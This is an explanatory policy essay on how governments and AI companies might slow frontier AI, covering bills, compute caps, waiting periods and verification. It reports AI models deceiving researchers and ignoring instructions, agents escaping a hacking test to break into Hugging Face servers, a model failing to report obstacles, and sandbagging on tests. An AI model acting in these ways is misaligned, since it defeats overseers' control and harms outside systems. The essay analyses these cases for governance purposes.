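| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who would test models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval for each advanced model | Binding federal safety standards |
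| Limits on the rate of progress | None | None | The regulator could set them |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced its outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. The regulator could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on development inputs such as compute. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties.

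The act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. If it became law on 1 January 2027, most provisions would start in July 2028. Amodei said in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents might be 6 to 12 months away. On his estimate, the ordinary rules would arrive too late, and the government would have to rely on the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders, which could halt a model almost at once.

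Other drafts also include emergency powers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described a July version of the FRONTIER Act that would in some circumstances let the secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. That version grew out of a 269-page June draft that would have blocked state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. By December the sponsors of all three proposals had dropped that idea. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

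None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again. They may have an easier time in the next Congress, because the Democrats will control it. A poll for Transformer, which Hashim and colleagues write for, also found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

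The 1992 law that halted American nuclear testing is a better guide to the politics of slowing AI than Nixon's order. But that law restricted only the government's tests of its own warheads, while a law to slow frontier AI would restrict companies that can sue, lobby and pay for election campaigns.

### What holds a company back

A company does not need permission from Congress to slow itself down. The obstacles are mostly financial, and Anthropic's initial public offering shows roughly how large they are. On 19 November 2026, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the largest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

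Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a filing with the securities regulator cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate the company would bring in $68 billion a year, and its shares were priced at about 26 times that amount. Such a price makes sense only if shareholders expect enormous growth. If they came to believe that Anthropic would hold back for years, the shares would probably fall a long way.

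In the filing, the company also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even if the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to nearly $90 billion a year, more than the company's current annual revenue. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing.

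These commitments oblige Anthropic to keep growing or find the money elsewhere, but not to train stronger models, because it could use the same chips to serve more customers with the models it has. This makes a long pause much harder than a short delay. Suppose that holding back new models for a month delayed all of the company's revenue growth by a month. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, and at that pace the delay would lower each quarter's revenue by about 12%, or $2 billion on a quarter of $17 billion. The loss would be smaller if new customers signed up for the old models anyway, and larger if existing customers left for a competitor.

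Customers' reactions are harder to predict, because some can switch to a rival's model far more easily than others. Anthropic's forced withdrawal in June is a partial test. Customers lost its two best models without notice, but the company still grew in the following quarter. The growth figures do not show how many customers left, and customers could blame the government for the interruption. They might be less patient with a company that chose to withhold a better model.

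Shareholders have limited legal power over a company's decision to delay a model for safety reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so directors who chose to delay would have a good defence in court. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its shareholders cannot easily say that they did not know. Companies face more pressure from the share price and the need to raise money again. Sam Altman seems to take that pressure seriously. He said in September that OpenAI would put off its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

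Staff can also overrule a company's leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A board that proposed a slowdown could face a similar revolt, though this one had not proposed one. Many employees own shares whose value depends on growth, and researchers who want to work on the strongest models can go to a competitor. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid this. But some researchers choose an employer for its caution, and Amodei relies on this when he talks of a race to the top.

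Competition law is an obstacle only for companies that want to slow down together. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a court could decide that this includes an agreement to hold back better products. A safety motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. It is therefore legally risky for a company to offer to slow down if its rivals do. A company that slows down alone makes no agreement, so the act does not apply to it. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all.

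### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

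OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, though no law required it to. It did so a day before its annual developer conference, when several competitors were releasing models every few weeks. Anyone who thinks companies always give in to commercial pressure has to explain this decision.

The sacrifice was limited, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, and all three stayed on sale. At the conference, the company announced products meant to make AI more independent and persistent. It did not say it would stop or slow the training of later models, and cancelling a public release does not prevent a company from using the model internally.

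OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for the cancelled model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The cancellation therefore kept one badly behaved model from the public and may have set OpenAI back several weeks, but it delayed the frontier by very little, if at all.

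Such safety standards are more like an army refusing delivery of a missile that failed its tests than like a country renouncing missiles. The army still wants a missile and expects the manufacturer to fix the fault. The standards slow development only when faults are hard to fix, and they depend on the company's willingness to look for them. The day after the announcement, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

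### Could private ownership make restraint easier?

Private ownership may help, because few companies are involved. The Center for American Progress counts three American developers with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as others working at the frontier. A regulator could deal with six companies far more easily than with the thousands that make ordinary chemicals.

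A national rule would also bind all the American companies at once, though not their foreign competitors. Each company's closest competitors are mostly American, so much of what it fears from slowing alone is being overtaken by them. If they all had to slow together, their ranking need not change, and investors would have less reason to move money between them. This effect was irrelevant to Nixon because he had only one programme to stop. A company might try to escape the rule by moving abroad, but the order of June 2026 suggests that the government would use export controls to stop it from taking its models.

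Private ownership also separates the regulator from the builder. When a state gives up its own weapon, some part of the armed forces usually loses money and status, and may resist. No American agency would lose its main programme if Congress slowed the AI companies. But the government still has a stake in AI progress. It buys AI for civilian and secret military work, and Trump has said that American policy is to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI.

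AI companies influence the rules in a way that no weapons laboratory did. Even Anthropic, which asks for a law to pace the frontier, has pushed for less in private. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. In his view, Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Amodei's November essay asked for considerably more. The criticism may have had some effect, or the draft bill may have asked for what the company thought Congress would accept.

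The last argument for private ownership is that a company can act when its government will not. Examples are the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the short waiting period Anthropic is trying out. Nobody at Fort Detrick could have closed the biological programme on their own authority if Nixon had wanted to keep it. Restraint could therefore begin in more places in frontier AI, although each covers only part of the industry.

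A company that restrains itself may also anger its government. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, after the company tried to negotiate terms for providing AI for classified systems. The administration wanted to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The dispute was about how the military could use existing models, not about slowing development, but a company thinking of holding back a model the armed forces wanted would have to consider it.

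Giving a president wide powers to stop AI models carries a risk that Nixon's order did not, because his order could not favour one business over another. A president who decides which companies may release a model could reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress imagines only one party getting early access to a powerful model before an election. It accepts that the executive may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants such decisions to be public and open to challenge in court. These safeguards would slow the government down a little, but they would also make companies more willing to accept the power.

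### How China differs

China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are also private companies, but their government can demand more of them. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. Regulators can also act quickly against a powerful company. In November 2020, they halted the financial company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest ever at that time, two days before trading was due to begin.

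A decision by China's leaders to slow frontier AI would therefore be closer to Nixon's order than anything an American president could do alone. The leaders would face no serious challenge in court and no delay from a hostile legislature. They would still have to make local officials and ambitious companies obey, and they would need new rules for research inside companies, because the existing ones mostly concern services for the public. Chinese companies have less freedom than American ones to hold back when the government wants them to hurry.

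The two governments' different powers over companies could cause trouble if one country stopped first and hoped that the other would follow. China's leaders could answer an American slowdown within weeks by ordering one in China. If China moved first, an American president could ask companies for promises and restrict the release of their models, but would need Congress to pass a general limit on development.

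## Where could a developer stop when capability grows by degrees?

Whoever slows frontier AI first, whether Congress, China's leaders or a single company, has to decide exactly what to stop. South Africa could count its six bombs and take them apart, but an AI developer has no such object to give up, because each new model mostly does the same things as the last one, but better.

Kahn and Horowitz, writing in AI Frontiers in June 2025, argue that nuclear weapons and AI give states power in different ways. A state either has a nuclear weapon or it does not, and even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other governments treat that state. The Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites that month showed how much other governments care about whether a state gets the bomb. An old machine gun or aircraft carrier has no such effect, because its value depends on how well it performs.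 Kahn and Horowitz think AI is like the machine gun in this respect, so merely having it gives a state little power.

If they are right, a government that wants to hold back has no obvious thing to renounce. It already uses AI and could only promise not to go beyond some level of capability. Any level will look arbitrary, because a model just below it is almost as useful and dangerous as one just above it.

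Each small step forward also looks harmless. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and each is 10% better than the last at finding flaws in software. No release is an obvious place to stop, yet after two years its models are more than three times as good at this as when it started.

Weapons programmes also advanced by degrees until the first bomb. Sweden gave up advanced research and Switzerland gave up studies and plans, so both stopped partway. But they knew they were stopping short of a bomb, and they could point to physical steps they had not taken. Sweden, for example, had not built a reprocessing plant. AI researchers do not agree on what the equivalent of the first bomb would be.

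### Could self-improvement be the sharp divide?

Kahn and Horowitz concede that superintelligence might create a divide like the nuclear one by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage. They call the idea ambiguous and unproven, and add that AI is valuable to states long before that point. Their concession matters more now. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

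Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement covers a broad spectrum of activities, which would leave a developer no definite starting point at which to stop. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks that no model can do this yet, that one may be able to soon, and that any company would be wrong to let it.

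The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* picks an intermediate milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Group members' median forecasts for this fall between 2027 and 2030. They are confident that aggressive pacing should start at about that point, but they disagree about whether it should start now. No company will actually have to choose between its engineers and AI, so people could argue for months about whether one had passed the milestone. The group warns that developers might reach more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that this one had been passed.

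The strategic value of AI could therefore jump after a long, gradual climb, and nobody would know in advance where. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough and that the driver has to stop. This is a good objection to a slowdown that nobody uses to learn anything, but it is weaker against Amodei's version, in which researchers would use the extra time to make models safer and so, in a sense, clear the fog.

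### Capping a matter of degree

Gradual progress also allows partial restraint, whereas a first bomb can only be given up entirely. A developer can, for example, do a third less research.

Navies faced a similar problem a century ago, since a larger fleet is more useful than a smaller one at almost any size. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nevertheless limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. Slightly different limits would have worked just as well, as long as all five governments measured a ton in the same way. But the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, and the navies were soon competing to build those instead. The governments had also agreed to the limits together, so the treaty shows only that governments can cap a matter of degree, not that one would do so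 alone.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tries to estimate what a partial limit would do to AI. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every six months would then double every year. This result depends on an assumption, which the paper calls contestable, that AI cannot accelerate its own progress through better software alone. The estimate is therefore least reliable if AI can do this, which is the situation that worries Amodei most.

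Agreeing to slow down is easier than agreeing on what to limit. Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing is popular but "no one knows what that means". As a result, opponents attack measures that supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. The proposals so far would limit what models can do, how much compute goes into research, how soon a new model may help build the next, or when training starts.

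### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold stops a developer from training or using a model that scores above a certain level on tests, at least until its safety measures improve. Amodei favours a version of this. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Reece, a software developer, thinks Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders worry more about how far ahead of people it gets.

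The regulator needs a score to compare with the limit. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number, with more weight on risky skills such as automating AI research. Some of the tests would stay private so that companies could not train for them.

A company could still cheat by training a model to do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumped. Auditors could also use AI to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to sandbag. Even an honest company can fully test a model only after building it, so it may discover that it has crossed the line when the model is already running on its computers.

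Limiting the compute used in training avoids this, since a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. But a fixed limit covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that the number of new models above such limits would grow faster each year. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Because that limit rises with the largest run, regulators could use it to decide which developers to watch, but it would not stop any of them from training larger models.

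Training compute is also an increasingly poor guide to capability. Early in 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws were based on the assumption that better models would come from larger pretraining runs. Companies were already turning to models that get better results by reasoning for longer when they answer a question, without a larger pretraining run.

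Another option is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75% at full speed and about 40% with this rule. With three leading companies, that works out to roughly 1% per company per month, a rate at which the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and calls its own figure "enormously high".

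It described this as probably the ideal system if governments could run it well. A safer company could go faster, and a company that caught its model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it. But the estimates would depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would try to influence that judgement, and a government could use it against a firm it disliked. By December, Lifland was saying that pacing based on such assessments was not the right method for now. His group prefers to limit compute, while Amodei puts more hope in linking capability to safety.

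### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute limits the share of its chips that a company may use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a company would measure that share. It would log every job on its chips, convert different kinds of chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Then it would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

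The example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. After the change, it uses about a fifth for that research and 51% for serving customers. The company can therefore earn more from its existing models while it slows down, if enough customers want them.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed much tighter limits. At least 70% of compute would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. If the customers' share rose to 100%, the company would have to stop training, so the same rule could bring about anything from a mild slowdown to a pause.

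A cap on the share of compute used for research would not limit the total, though. If a company cut research from 64% to 20% of its compute but tripled its supply of chips, it would use almost as much compute for research as before. A rule meant to last for years would have to limit the total or lower the percentage as companies grew.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but admit they cannot define this crisply. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. In a fuller version of the proposal on its own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) worry most about companies misclassifying such work or doing it on someone else's computers. A company could also pay another firm to generate training data, or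 train on its customers' conversations.

One way to discourage companies from labelling capability work as safety research is to make them publish the code and results of that research. A company that secretly improved its models this way would be funding discoveries its competitors could use. But a company might also keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and allow some exceptions to publication.

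More safety research does not by itself slow the growth of capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economist's model of how a company divides its compute, and finds that new capabilities arrive later only if the extra compute for safety comes from capabilities research. If it comes from customers, they arrive on the same dates. In the baseline case, giving safety research more of the customers' compute early on cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better, or about the same.

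This seriously challenges the idea that slowing down is what matters. But Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every new capability and can take away only a limited amount of service from customers. The model compares ways of using that modest budget, so it has little bearing on a slowdown of many years.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period that begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The period applies only to research on improving future models, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it. He argues that even 14 days prevents the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor immediately, and gives human researchers some time to study the model first.

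The AI Futures Project suggested a delay of about nine months, rather than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. Under its rule, a company could release its newest model to the public at once, but its own researchers would have to wait before using it to improve AI. The group thinks giving outsiders access first would help society respond. However, if the rule covered only a developer's own staff, a competitor could buy access and use the model for AI research straight away.

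Someone has to decide when a waiting period for safety testing begins and which models it covers. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the final one may differ little from one saved weeks earlier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash (a short code calculated from a model's exact contents) of each version it wants to use. The wait would begin when the auditor received the hash, and the developer could use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended.

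The rule in that proposal would apply once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company might claim that its new model was below that threshold, so the post adds a penalty for claims that turn out to be wrong. This baseline also makes it harder to avoid the rule through a series of small improvements, each of which could be too small to count if compared only with the previous version.

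Anthropic's rule likewise leaves the company to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether a piece of work is "aimed at" improving capabilities. An engineer who asks the new model to speed up the company's data-processing software may be helping to train the next model without thinking of the work as AI research.

A waiting period and a compute cap also take effect at different times. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, but much of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. A waiting period does little at first and more later, when a new model is a much better researcher than the old one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose a waiting period, because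 if they are right it will slow research only a little.

### Delayed training runs

Delaying a training run is the simplest of these measures to announce, because it changes only a starting date. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei says that neither a security incident nor credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

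Such a delay can easily look larger than it is. Only the company knows whether it would have been ready in November or whether a chip shortage would have held it up anyway. While it waits, it can test ideas in small experiments and keep training its existing model, and the large run then benefits from what it has learned. The post on waiting periods gives this as a reason not to block training itself, because better methods would accumulate and then produce a larger jump in capability.

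How much a company stops therefore matters more than when it stops. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes two kinds of pause. A company could stop only its large training runs, or it could also stop small-scale capabilities research. A company acting alone could define either kind by its own teams and projects, which would be much easier than finding a definition that fits every developer. Anthropic's delay is a short pause of the narrower kind, limited to one run.

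### How much time would these measures buy?

The following estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | A rapid acceleration of AI progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
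| 60- to 90-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing would add a year or two, but even the 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year.

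The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would let a company do research at 2.0 times the speed of unaided humans, while the old one allows 1.9 times. In a 60-day wait, the company would do 114 days' worth of unaided work instead of 120, and it could make up the missing six in three days once the new model was available. If the old model allowed only 1.0 times, the same wait would set the company back 30 days. A waiting period therefore has more effect when each model is a big improvement on the last.

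All these numbers are very uncertain. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the rule would cover every small improvement. He calls this assumption generous, and Amodei's law would apply only to significantly more capable models. Lifland's results agree with Gould and Bostock's, but both rely on the same model, so an error in it would affect both.

Häggström did a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days each time gives humanity 84 extra days. He considers this a pitiful offer from Anthropic, which could abandon the project altogether. By the standard of the AI Futures Project's model, his figure is generous to the company. It is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found, because he deliberately assumed that no progress would happen during the waits.

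Others give the company more credit. Reece accepts that 14 days is short but thinks it would be effective against a runaway loop in which models improve one another without review. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), argued that Anthropic was not only delaying a run but also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, the modelled estimate of two or three days may be too low, because it assumes that other research continues as before. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique before a longer wait becomes necessary.

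The calculation would change if a company found a serious fault in a new model during a short wait, because it would then have a reason to hold the model back for much longer. The forecasts do not include this possibility. Two weeks may be enough to notice that a model deceives its users in ordinary work, but it is probably too short to reveal problems that appear only when many copies work together for a long time. For this reason, the post on waiting periods suggests lengthening the wait as models improve.

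Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace earlier in 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune in September 2026 that these changes were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. The 14-day wait is more predictable than the training delay because it has a fixed length and applies to future models, but Anthropic can still shorten or abandon it at any time.

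## Could a rival see a slowdown and believe it?

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from a distance whether it keeps to its 14-day wait, and no treaty obliges the company to prove that it does. But a slowdown that nobody can see loses much of its value, because a government willing to slow down in return cannot respond to a step it does not know about or does not believe. The country that slows first also needs early warning if its rival uses the time to overtake it.

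A country can open its laboratories to visitors to help show that it has slowed down, but without a treaty it has no right to inspect anyone else's. To find out what a rival is doing, it has to rely on satellites, spies, trade records and whatever the rival publishes.

### Nuclear tests and hidden germ factories

The Soviet testing halt of 1985 to 1987 was easy to check. Seismographs thousands of kilometres away can pick up the waves from an underground nuclear explosion. A 1-kiloton blast in hard rock, about a fifteenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, registers as roughly a magnitude 4 earthquake. A tester can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which limits what seismographs can detect. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismographs could monitor explosions above about 10 kilotons with high confidence, but not those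 below 1 or 2.

Gorbachev also let in American scientists. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences made an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. American officials could tell from the seismographs that the Soviet Union had stopped testing, but they still had doubts about why it had stopped and how long it would hold off.

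The Soviet biological weapons programme was far harder to see. The 1972 convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. It put much of the new work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. A satellite could photograph the buildings but could not show which germs were growing in them. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 20 years after Nixon's decision.

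Soviet officials had as much trouble believing that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir that he assumed the United States was hiding a programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he was right, the FBI was giving the Soviets reason to doubt a halt that others in the American government wanted them to believe in.

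The United States could tolerate 20 years of not knowing what its rival was doing because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that slowed its AI development would need to know within months if a rival was racing ahead.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Frontier AI needs enormous buildings and electricity supplies, which, like a nuclear test, are hard to hide. But a rival can see almost nothing of what the chips inside are doing, much as it would struggle to tell a germ factory from a medicine factory.

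| What outsiders can observe | What it tells them | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, from satellite images and building permits | Where the chips are and roughly how many there could be | Whether they are training models or serving customers |
| Power supply and use | The most computing that could be going on | What the computing is for |
| Chip sales and imports | How fast a country is adding compute | Smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad |
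| Released models | What a developer could build some time ago | Stronger models that it keeps for itself |
| Papers, job advertisements and former staff | What a developer is interested in | Its best algorithms |

A rough calculation shows why counting buildings is not enough. Suppose a developer wants to hide a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 290,000 Nvidia H100s, AI chips released in 2022 that each perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. Each chip would draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The total would be about 400 megawatts, roughly what 300,000 American homes use.

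It would be hard to build a secret data centre of that size. But a country that already had 10 gigawatts of AI data centres could do the run on 4% of its chips without building anything. An algorithm that halved the computing needed would reduce this to 2% without changing anything outside the laboratory. Training tends to use power steadily for weeks, while customers' demand rises and falls with the working day, so a watcher might find a clue in the electricity figures. But an operator could disguise the pattern by giving the chips other work at quiet times.

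A pause has the same problem. If a country stopped all training but let people keep using existing models, its data centres might be as busy as before. A rival watching by satellite could not tell that training had stopped, though it would start to suspect it after about a year without stronger new models.

Unreleased models are even harder to observe. The attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, according to *Who Will Take the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The models escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for the answers. Outsiders learned what the unreleased model could do because it attacked another company and OpenAI disclosed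 the attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed attacks of this kind in July, and both paused training their new models. They had largely resumed by September, after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The restraint was real but brief, and the companies themselves were the main source of information about it. A Chinese official would have had no independent way to check when training stopped or how much of it stopped.

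METR tests public models on skills useful for AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those skills are getting harder to measure. A government trying to judge how far its rival lags behind would face this difficulty and would also be unable to see the rival's best models.

AI development is not equally visible in the United States and China. American companies file reports with securities regulators and face lawsuits and reporters, and some of their researchers resign and talk publicly. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, warned of the danger on the BBC after he left. Chinese developers work under a government that can keep much more out of the news. But many of them publish open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so foreigners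 can examine their models more closely than those of the leading American companies. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, compares this to publishing a recipe when other cooks only serve the dish. A Chinese company that wanted to hide its progress could stop publishing its weights.

### Could hardware checks be enough?

The best argument that a rival could verify a slowdown is that inspectors could monitor chips without having to understand the algorithms running on them. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. If inspectors knew where nearly all of these chips were and could check a sample of the computations run on them, a developer would struggle to hide a large training run.

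Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed such a scheme in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build a secret stock.

Sampling makes inspection more practical, because inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose that 4% of a country's chips are working on a forbidden run, as in the calculation above, and that a snapshot from any of them would expose it. If inspectors check 75 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of those working on the run is 1 − 0.96⁷⁵, or about 95%. If the country had ten times as many chips and the same share were on the forbidden run, inspectors would still need to check only about 75 for the same chance of finding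 one.

But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give examples of how chips escape notice. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, which would leave the hardware in another country. These cases show that the present accounting misses some chips, but not how many, and a few thousand missing chips would matter much less than a few hundred thousand.

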